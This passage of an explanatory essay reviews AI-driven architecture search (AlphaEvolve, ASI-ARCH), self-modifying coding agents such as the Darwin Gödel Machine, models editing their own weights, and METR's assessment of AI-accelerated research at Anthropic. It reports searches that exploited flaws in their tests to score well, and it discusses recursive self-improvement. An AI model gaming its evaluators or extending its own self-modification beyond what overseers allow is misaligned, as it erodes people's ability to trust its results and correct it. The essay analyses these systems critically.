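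Selection still contributes. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it could not build on earlier successes, the results were clearly worse on both mathematical tasks they tested. Using only a small language model also made the results worse.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method of the same general type, dating from 1969, needed 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer for about 75 per cent and improved on it for about 20 per cent.

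### What AlphaEvolve improved at Google

One of AlphaEvolve's improvements cut the total training time of Gemini itself by 1 per cent. Models spend much of their time multiplying large matrices, which chips do by dividing them into tiles. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size, which made one important kernel, or low-level program, 23 per cent faster on average.

These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 per cent. The new rule leaves the results of the multiplications unchanged, so it made Gemini slightly faster to train but no more intelligent.

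A saving of 1 per cent is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is small compared with normal progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which works out to a 1 per cent improvement about every three days.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the transformer's central operation, by 32 per cent in one configuration. A scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the design of Google's TPU chips, though the company's other design software caught the same waste later in the process.

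Novikov and colleagues described the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models as moderate, and said such gains took months to reach the next version. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It quoted the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the next generation of chips, but did not say how much it saved. The post also reported that the payments company Klarna had doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. These are the companies' own claims, and they lack the detail outsiders would need to check them.

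*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat the published results of Google's AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on Google.

### Activation functions and a misleading test

Work on activation functions shows both the strengths and weaknesses of evolutionary search. An activation function determines a unit's output from the sum of its inputs. The common function ReLU passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) started AlphaEvolve from ReLU and let it write any Python function within a compute limit. They scored each function by training small networks with it on simple mathematical curves, then testing the networks outside the range of the training data.

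The search first rediscovered activation functions that people already used, such as GELU and Swish, then began to combine known functions with waves. One combination scored 0.887, compared with 0.874 for GELU, on a test of whether networks can apply learned algorithms to larger problems. It was slightly less accurate than GELU on ImageNet.

Later in the search, some functions used statistics from a whole batch of examples. They scored much better on the small tests, but only because they exploited peculiarities of those tests. One of them, Turbulent, cut the test error on the curves to 0.030, from 0.079 for GELU, but its accuracy on ImageNet was only 61 per cent, compared with about 74 per cent for GELU.

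*Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2020) found that evolved activation functions worked best on the networks and data for which they had evolved, a problem older than language models. A better source of variations makes the evaluator more important, because the search finds the evaluator's flaws more quickly.

### What ASI-ARCH discovered

The most ambitious claim for AI-discovered architectures concerns ASI-ARCH, a system built by researchers mainly in Shanghai. Their paper first appeared in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a reference to the program that beat a world champion at Go. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retitled the revised version *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

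ASI-ARCH searches for better forms of linear attention. In a standard transformer, attention compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The search started from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention designed by humans.

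One language-model agent proposes an architecture and writes the code, another trains and tests it, and a third analyses the result for the next round. A candidate's score is the average of its training error, its benchmark performance, and a language model's grade for qualities such as novelty and elegance. The agents can also consult about 150 notes from roughly 100 human papers.

The search tested 1,773 architectures in very small models. The researchers retested about 150 of the most promising in models with 340 million weights, and 105 succeeded. They trained five of these with 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01 per cent across 14 accuracy tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison.

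Xu and colleagues call all 105 architectures state of the art. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which appears to describe the same search, says only that they beat DeltaNet. There are also several reasons to be cautious about the results.

- The best architecture beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the tests used during the search, but by only 0.25 points on six new tests.
- Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it. Either the improvement fails in this setting, or the tests are too noisy for a lead of 0.97 points to mean much.
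- All five finalists trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 per cent more text, but the comparison gave every model the same amount.

Xu and colleagues also emphasise that the number of successful architectures grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. Any search with a constant success rate would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the architectures kept getting better. Separate measurements do show some improvement late in the search.

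A language model also attributed 48.6 per cent of the ideas in the 105 successful architectures to human papers, 44.8 per cent to the system's own experiments, and 6.6 per cent to original thinking. These percentages are rough, but they suggest that the system mainly recombined human ideas and used experiments to choose among the combinations. Applying some of the lessons to other designs improved GLA by 2.05 points but Mamba2 by only 0.35.

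### Successors in 2026

*ASI-Evolve* extends the approach from architectures to preparing training data and designing training algorithms. A newer search, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), started from stronger human designs and needed to test only 63 candidates, about one twenty-eighth as many as ASI-ARCH.

Its best architecture, Context-First DeltaNet, adds another memory to an existing design called GDN2. One memory contributes the same output for every query, and the other's output depends on the query. To store a new item, the model updates the query-independent memory first, then updates the other to correct only the remaining error. If the correct value is 10 and the query-independent memory supplies 7, the other needs to supply only 3.

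The new architecture reportedly outperformed GDN2 and two other recent human designs, and it remained effective in models with about 1.3 billion weights. This is probably the strongest result of its kind so far, because the search was short and the comparison was with current designs. But the new architecture changes one component of a human design, and a model with 1.3 billion weights is far smaller than the leading ones.

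### Where the parts of current models came from

AI companies no longer publish the full architectures of their leading models, so any account of where their parts came from is incomplete. The account below is inferred from open models and published research.

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Attention and the transformer | Human design |
| Weights | Gradient descent, with data and goals that people chose |
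| Swish, which many open models use as an activation function | People proposed it, and an automated search that did not use evolution found it again |
| Squared ReLU, the activation function in NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models | Evolutionary search by So and colleagues at Google in 2021 |
| Some of the kernels and chip circuits behind Gemini | AlphaEvolve |

Squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output, is the best example of an evolved part in a large language model. According to So and colleagues, squared ReLU and one other evolved change together cut the compute needed to train a model of 500 million weights by about three quarters. But this search, too, began with the transformer.

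The computing needed for a search probably doesn't explain why evolved parts are so rare. ASI-ARCH used about 20,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, while Meta used about 31 million to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. If such a search reliably cut the computing needed to train a model of that size by 1 per cent, it would save about 15 times as much computing as it used. Either the gains usually disappear in larger models, or companies are using evolved parts without telling anyone. Narang's results and the ASI-ARCH figures make the first explanation more likely for most published designs.

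### Who chose the space and the test

None of the early searches widened its own search space. NEAT could make a network larger, but only with the kinds of mutation its programmers had provided. AutoML-Zero could combine its basic operations in new ways but could not add to them. AlphaEvolve can in principle write any program, so it hardly needs a wider space, but that ability comes from the language model people gave it. It can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts, which is a small step towards changing how it searches.

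People still write the evaluators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's evaluator as "typically provided by the user". Writing one can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions.

Some recent systems use AI for part of the judging. AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. In ASI-ARCH, a language model supplied a third of each score, but people chose that share and set two reference points on the model's scale, 5 for DeltaNet and 10 for Gated DeltaNet.

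*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can change their own instructions as well as the program they are improving. The project's files include the test procedure, but people chose the benchmark problems and defined the score. The score measures how far an optimizer gets from its starting point toward the best possible answer, so someone must already know that answer.

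### What would vindicate the evolutionary route

The modest version of the evolution claim would be confirmed if leading developers adopted an evolved architecture or learning method because it clearly beat the best human-designed alternative. It would have to win with the same total computing power, including the power used by the search, and on tests that the search had never used. Its lead would also have to hold as models grew from a billion weights to the size of the leading ones, and another group would have to reproduce the result. To credit evolution, researchers would need to show that the same language model did worse with the same computing power but without selection.

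De Garis's stronger claim, that evolution can go beyond what people can design, needs a stricter test. One option is to train the language model only on texts written before 2017, when the transformer appeared, and start the search from the networks of that time. If the search found something as good as the transformer, it would have made a major advance that was not in the model's training data. A search that started without any human-trained model and overtook current architectures would be even stronger evidence, but nothing since AutoML-Zero suggests that this is close.

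## Whether systems that rewrite themselves keep improving

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, but it can do little to change how it searches. In recursive self-improvement, the improver itself has to get better. The strictest design for such a system is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003.

### Why nobody runs a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. The proof must show that making the change now is better than keeping the current code and searching longer, given the chance of finding a better change later.

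Some rewrites are easy to prove to be improvements. If a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, a short proof shows that 100 × 101 ÷ 2 gives the same total in far fewer steps. Proving that a change improves an AI agent is much harder. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which seems bound to help a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup. The effect depends on how a language model with billions of weights responds to the tool and on which tasks the agent is given, and nobody has axioms from which to deduce either.

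A Gödel machine would have to reject the tool even if the tool would have helped. If its assumptions about the world were accurate, it would make no change whose expected effect was harmful, but it would rarely make any change. Yampolskiy adds that designs of this kind search all possible programs up to some length, which would take far too much computation.

In the 1990s Schmidhuber had worked on a less demanding rule, the success-story algorithm. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey he co-wrote, describes it as a way to undo self-modifications that do not speed up reward in the long term. Suppose a program has earned 2 points an hour since it started, 3 since its first change to itself, and 2.5 since its second. The program undoes the second change because the rate since then is lower than the rate since the first. Today's self-modifying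 systems also rely on trial and measurement instead of proof.

### Getting better at tasks and getting better at improving

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels of self-change. Self-modification alters code without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection. Self-improvement raises performance, but the method of improving stays the same, so the gains shrink once the program has found the easy ones. For self-improvement to be recursive, the program must also get "better at getting better". Inventing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory would not.

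Scores alone often can't show which of these is happening. Suppose an agent's score rises from 20 to 30, then 38, then 44. The gains shrink from 10 points to 8 to 6, which looks like ordinary self-improvement, but the last improvement may have been much harder to find than the first. The original agent might have gained only 2 points where its descendant gained 6. Growing gains can mislead too, if somebody switched to a better language model or increased the budget. The direct test is to give the old and new versions the same program and the same resources, and see which improves the program more.

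### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes from a team that includes Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019. It evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model act. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only this one, and repeats the following steps.

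1. It chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then writes a proposal for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own scaffold, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best performers attempt a further 140.
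5. Every child that still works goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to a weight w. For an agent that solves a fraction a of its tasks and has n working children,

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Suppose the archive has three agents. One scores 50 per cent and has no children, so its weight is 0.5. Another has the same score but four children, so its weight is 0.1. The third scores 20 per cent and has no children, so its weight is about 0.047. Their chances of being chosen as a parent are 77, 15 and 7 per cent. The weak agent keeps a small chance because it may contain an idea that becomes useful later. In the main run, the ancestors of the best agent included two that scored worse than their parents.

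### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The main run took 80 iterations over about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. It used SWE-bench, whose tasks are reported problems in real Python projects, and a second run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with versions that each lacked one of its parts.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
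|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the whole of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The version in which the starting agent made every change is the most informative, because the agent making the changes stayed the same throughout. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two thirds of the full system's 30-point gain. The other 11 points are evidence that the later agents had become better at modifying agents. The share of child agents that could still edit code also suggests this, since it was 51.3 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every change.

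This is the experiment's best evidence of recursive improvement, but it is not overwhelming, because an 11-point gap on 200 tasks is only a little more than twice its standard error. The full run also cost about twice as much as the run with a fixed improver. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, so at least the Polyglot result was not a single lucky run.

The agents learned to view files by line and replace short passages instead of whole files. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, which uses more computation. The researchers acknowledge that the higher-scoring agents cost more to run. Some of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each task.

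Many of the changes were still useful with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting scaffold scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 per cent. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, adding just over a point with either of two Claude models.

The language model's weights never changed, and the agents could not alter the archive's rules, the formula for choosing parents, the tests or the separate model that proposed improvements. A better scaffold can help a model use its abilities more fully, but it cannot retrain the model, so this kind of improvement has a limit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting future agents rewrite their own training code, which would remove that limit at a much higher cost.

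### What later systems could change

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents differently. Zhang and colleagues explain in their paper on introspection that it estimates the long-term promise of an agent's whole line of descent. An agent that scores 40 but whose descendants reach 55 might then be a better choice than one that scores 45 and whose descendants get no further. This is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, because the agent that codes best doesn't necessarily produce the best descendants.

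*递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports a comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark. From a starting score of 60.0 per cent, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3. The Huxley version's score was only slightly higher, but it needed only a little over a third of the time. However, people wrote the new selection rule, so the speedup is not an example of a system improving its own search.

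Hyperagents goes further by making the procedure for modifying agents editable. According to Yu and colleagues, it achieved gains in several domains. In their own system, HADA, agents can also change their own instructions, and the programs the agents wrote beat the best human designs they were compared with on three types of problem. But this doesn't show that the agents became better at writing instructions, which would require a comparison with agents whose instructions never changed.

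The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator evolve with the agents, so the test can keep getting harder. The system divides its run into periods to keep the scores steady enough to guide the search. But a score of 60 under one evaluator may not mean the same as 60 under the next, so showing long-term progress still requires a test that stays the same throughout.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let agents from different branches of the family tree share their code changes and records of failed tasks. Their system solved 71.0 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, while their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 56.7 per cent with the same number of agents.

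Progress also sped up in the middle and later stages, which Weng and colleagues suggest may be due to accumulated experience. But they replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last 10 of 30 iterations. The late speedup is poor evidence of self-acceleration, because the new model could have caused it. The comparison between the two systems is still fair, because both got the upgrade at the same point.

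AIDE² applies the method to agents that do machine-learning research. Huxiu reports that in eight days of autonomous work it found seven successive improvements to its search strategy, memory and handling of context. Each accepted version carried out the next round of research. The final agent matched or beat one that engineers had tuned by hand on four benchmarks not used in the process. So the improvements were useful beyond the original tests, but we can't tell from their number whether they were coming faster or getting larger.

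### Models that edit their own weights

Two papers from November 2026 let a language model change its own weights directly, without gradient descent. Both build on the fact that a layer's output is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. If wrong answers tend to lie further along some direction than right ones, an edit can weaken the layer's output in that direction:

W_new = W − αuuᵀW

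W is the layer's table of weights, u is the direction as a vector of length 1, and α is the fraction of the output along u to remove. If a layer outputs (4, 3), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the edited layer outputs (2, 3).

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, tested a chain in which each edited model wrote the next round of edits. In each round, a model with 27 billion weights answered 500 mathematics problems four times each and studied its own mistakes. In each of eight independent sessions, it then wrote a program to edit its weights. They tested the edits on another 500 problems that the model could not see and kept the best one if it raised the score.

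| Round | Accuracy on the selection problems | Gain in points | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.95% | – | – |
| 1 | 75.15% | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 75.65% | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 75.75% | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 76.45% | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 76.45% | 0 | 0 |

The gains do not grow. Some may also be luck, because the best of eight useless edits will often score slightly above the original by chance. On 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent, a gain of 1.45 points, compared with 2.50 on the selection problems. Zhang and Li conclude that the edited model "keeps writing useful edits". To show that it had become a better editor, they would need to compare its edits with the original model's edits to the same weights.

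Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, report a larger gain of 6.6 points on 490 unseen problems, from a base of about 57 per cent. The most successful edit raised a single setting, the time-step bias, in all the linear-attention layers. This setting affects how quickly a layer's memory fades. After the edit, fewer answers hit the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached that limit. The improvement was real, but much of it came from finishing answers rather than from better mathematical reasoning.

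Fan and colleagues had a model edit itself in eight sessions. Each session started from the original weights, so later edits replaced earlier ones instead of building on them, and the model withdrew its edit in five of the sessions. Huxiu describes the rising line in their plot as eight consecutive rounds of improvement, but the experiment is evidence that a model can improve itself once, not that the gains compound.

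The paper also claims that the ability emerges with scale. A model with 2 billion weights made no edit, models with 4 and 9 billion damaged themselves, and one with 27 billion improved itself. This resembles a threshold, but the comparison was not quite equal. The 27-billion-weight model succeeded in sessions with a shorter limit on answer length, which left time for more tests. With the answer length that all sizes shared, it also failed to improve itself and withdrew its edit.

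### Self-correction without outside feedback

The simplest form of self-improvement is to ask a model to check its answer and try again. Zhang and colleagues review several studies in which this soon stopped working. Gains from the Self-Refine method levelled off after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and often made their answers worse when they tried.

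A model that reviews its own answers can lower its score. Suppose it gets 75 of 100 answers right, then on review corrects 20 per cent of its wrong answers but spoils 10 per cent of its right ones. It gains 5 correct answers and loses 7.5, so its score falls to 72.5. If those rates stay the same, further reviews bring the score towards about 67, where the gains and losses balance. A model that started at 50 would improve with each review but level off at about 67 too.

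If a reliable outside program marks the answers, however, the model can leave the right ones alone and revise only the wrong ones. With the same correction rate and no right answers made wrong, the number correct would rise from 75 to 80 in the first round and keep rising. Real models eventually run out of errors they can correct, but they don't have to lose their earlier gains. This is why nearly all the systems above rely on benchmarks instead of the agent's self-assessment.

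### Model collapse

When each model trains on the output of the one before, rare material tends to disappear. Shumailov and colleagues described this process, called model collapse, in 2024. Suppose a fact appears in one out of every 1,000 sentences, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it's missing, the successor can't learn it from that text, and neither can any later model in the chain.

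The usual remedy is fresh data. If every generation also trains on the original human writing, the fact remains available, and new observations can add facts that no earlier model had learned. But human data doesn't fully solve the problem if it is mixed with too much poor machine-written text. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a very small proportion of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from helping.

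Another remedy is to filter the output with a reliable test, such as the rules that decided AlphaZero's games. For example, a model can train on its own proofs if a checker rejects the invalid ones. The checker adds information that the model's output lacked, but it does not guarantee variety. A model could fill its training data with thousands of correct but nearly identical proofs, so developers also need to choose problems that require different ideas.

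Model collapse is therefore a serious objection to a closed loop with no evaluator, but a much weaker one to systems that run experiments or check their results. It also matters little for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which never trains its language model.

### The cost of checking each change

Reliable evaluation can take many tokens. *The RSI Tax* (2026) compares the tokens that agents use to improve themselves with those they use on ordinary tasks. Three methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, used more tokens on self-improvement than on the tasks in all four settings tested. Checking accounted for 74.8 to 93.6 per cent of the self-improvement tokens, largely because the methods ran many candidate versions on test tasks.

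The problem gets worse as improvements become smaller. Suppose two versions each attempt n tasks and solve about half of them. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.5/n), or 5 percentage points for 200 tasks. For a gain of d, expressed as a fraction, to be about twice the standard error, each version has to attempt 2/d² tasks. The costs below use the Darwin Gödel Machine team's estimate of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks.

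| Gain to detect | Tasks needed | Cost of testing one new version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | $1,200 |
| 5 points | 800 | $4,700 |
| 2 points | 5,000 | $29,000 |
| 1 point | 20,000 | $117,000 |

Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of tests needed to detect it. A system can therefore stall while useful changes remain, because it can no longer run enough tests to distinguish them from luck. Comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tests needed, but smaller improvements still require many more.

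Some systems reduce the money and time spent on testing agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine dropped broken agents after 10 tasks, and its Polyglot tests cost only about $5 for 60 tasks because they used a cheaper model. A system called ELITE goes further by combining ideas from several agents without scoring each one, though people still needed a benchmark to find out that it had worked. Huxiu reports that ELITE reached 85.6 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 86.7, in about a ninth of the time.

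Cheap checks also risk teaching agents the peculiarities of a small test. RRSI tries to prevent this by limiting the size of each change and having a critic look for tricks that would help only on the benchmark. According to Huxiu, its largest gains over a version without these limits were 6.0 points on the tasks used for evolution and 4.3 points on unfamiliar benchmarks. These gains suggest that some of the spending on checks is worthwhile.

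### Whether the rate of improvement has risen

None of these systems has shown an increasing rate of improvement over several rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to showing that a system can become better at improving itself, because its evolving improvers beat a fixed one. But progress can still slow if the remaining improvements become harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe their result as a step towards self-accelerating AI and do not claim to have achieved it.

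The evidence also seems to contradict the strongest sceptical view, that self-modification soon stops producing anything useful. AIDE² found seven improvements in succession, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent built on a long series of changes. Limited recursive improvement therefore seems real, but sustained acceleration is unproven. Most of these experiments were short and changed only the scaffold or a very small part of the weights, so they provide little evidence about a system that could redesign its whole training process.

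### An experiment that would show acceleration

A convincing experiment would separate the improver's skill from the difficulty of the next improvement. Researchers could run a self-modifying system for ten rounds and save the agent at the end of each. They would use the same language model throughout or, if the system edits the model's weights, allow only the system's own changes. Each round would run without human help and on a fixed budget that includes checking.

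They would then take the agents saved after rounds 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and give each the same collection of programs to improve. The collection should include both weak and strong agents, because an improver might be good only at fixing obvious faults. An outside group would score the improved versions, or children, on new, hidden tasks. If the later agents produced better children, they would have become better at improving programs.

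That comparison would show whether the improver had become more skilled, but to show acceleration, the gain per round in the main run would also have to grow over at least four or five consecutive rounds. The researchers should choose the scale beforehand, since a percentage score has a ceiling and the choice of scale affects whether progress looks steady, as it does with chess ratings. One suitable measure is the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the agent completes half the time.

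A control run in which the original agent made every change would show how much progress was possible without a better improver. With ten full runs and ten control runs, one lucky discovery could not decide the result. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price per run, all twenty would cost about $320,000, plus the cost of the hidden tests. A large AI company could afford this, and even a negative result would be useful if it showed whether the improvers had stopped getting better or the improvements had become too hard to find.

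## Whether AI now drives its own development

AI companies are running a much larger version of the loop in the experiments on self-editing agents, with researchers using the latest models to help build the next ones. This process is very different from the way de Garis evolved circuits. The language model does work similar to a junior engineer's, writing code that people can read, launching training runs and reporting the results. Gradient descent then sets the next model's weights. Those weights are as hard to understand as an evolved circuit, but people chose the overall design, and selection happens only when somebody tests several versions and keeps the best.

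The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation" in its *Technical primer* (2026). It notes that many people reserve "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention. That is the narrowest of the usual definitions, so a company could have a strong feedback loop for years without meeting it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

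The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, records of computing power, and the history of improvements to the company's algorithms. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

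One measure of progress is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Some of its members disagreed about how to read the evidence.

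METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it considers this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has risen to 1.9 times its old level, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would still be about 1.2 times the old one.

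METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One may be the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to these models. People developed that approach, so a faster pace is not by itself evidence that AI is improving AI.

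METR also looked for bottlenecks that might halt progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, better algorithms or computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one, but it changed its mind about several during the assessment and is not confident in the result.

AI helped mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Many of METR's conclusions matched his own, he said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

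### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

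The deletions matter most for the claim about causes. Readers can see that the index began to rise faster, but not why. METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were deleted, so readers have to trust its judgement on the figure of 80 per cent. METR does not accept payment from the companies for its work, though they give it access to their models.

The index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress may be slower on work that is hard to define or check. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index sometimes understates how useful a model is in practice.

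Anthropic put the speed-up at at least 1.5-fold in its September document on Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7-fold in a later one on Haiku 5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. These figures all come from Anthropic's own testing, so they don't independently confirm one another. The latest models are also at the end of the trend line, where one or two unusually good ones can change the slope a lot.

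OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. That is about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole field since late 2024, and far from a doubling, though the comparison is rough because the periods and versions of the index differ. One explanation for the difference between the two companies is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, as Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

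### Why code and self-reports overstate the speed-up

AI companies have published other measures that rose much faster than the index.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per Anthropic engineer | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Speed-up reported by Anthropic staff | About 6 times with Claude Mythos 5 | About 12 times in October 2026 |
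| Agents' working time per OpenAI researcher per day | Half an eight-hour day earlier in 2026 | 5.7 eight-hour days in October 2026 |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | Pace before October 2025 | 1.9 times that pace since then |

The index comes closest to measuring progress, and it shows by far the smallest speed-up. The other rows mostly measure activity or people's impressions of it.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an eightfold rise in lines of code and says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added in May 2026. Anthropic warns that the rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Someone who once fixed a fault in ten lines may now accept a hundred from the model, or ask for charts that nobody would have bothered to program by hand.

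Producing useful code faster may not speed up research much if something else, such as computing power, is the bottleneck. Suppose ten researchers share chips that can run 100 experiments a week. If agents let each researcher prepare 100 experiments a week instead of 10, the chips still run only 100 in total. The researchers can choose the best 100 out of 1,000, which is a real gain, but probably much less than tenfold. OpenAI similarly warned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments.

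The share of research led by Claude is more relevant, because it concerns who does the main part of a task. The Russian business site Inc. reports that people supervised all the work in the 26 per cent led by Claude, and that AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research. But a share of tasks is a poor measure of their importance. If Claude led every routine test while people led the few projects that determined the next model's design, the share would be high, but people would still control the pace of development.

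Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. The twelvefold figure comes mainly from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. METR called the answers very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought, and because speeding up individual workers does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May, which the company had cited as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The objections apply equally to survey answers that suggest an enormous speed-up.

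### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) gives a three-step argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the deleted evidence.

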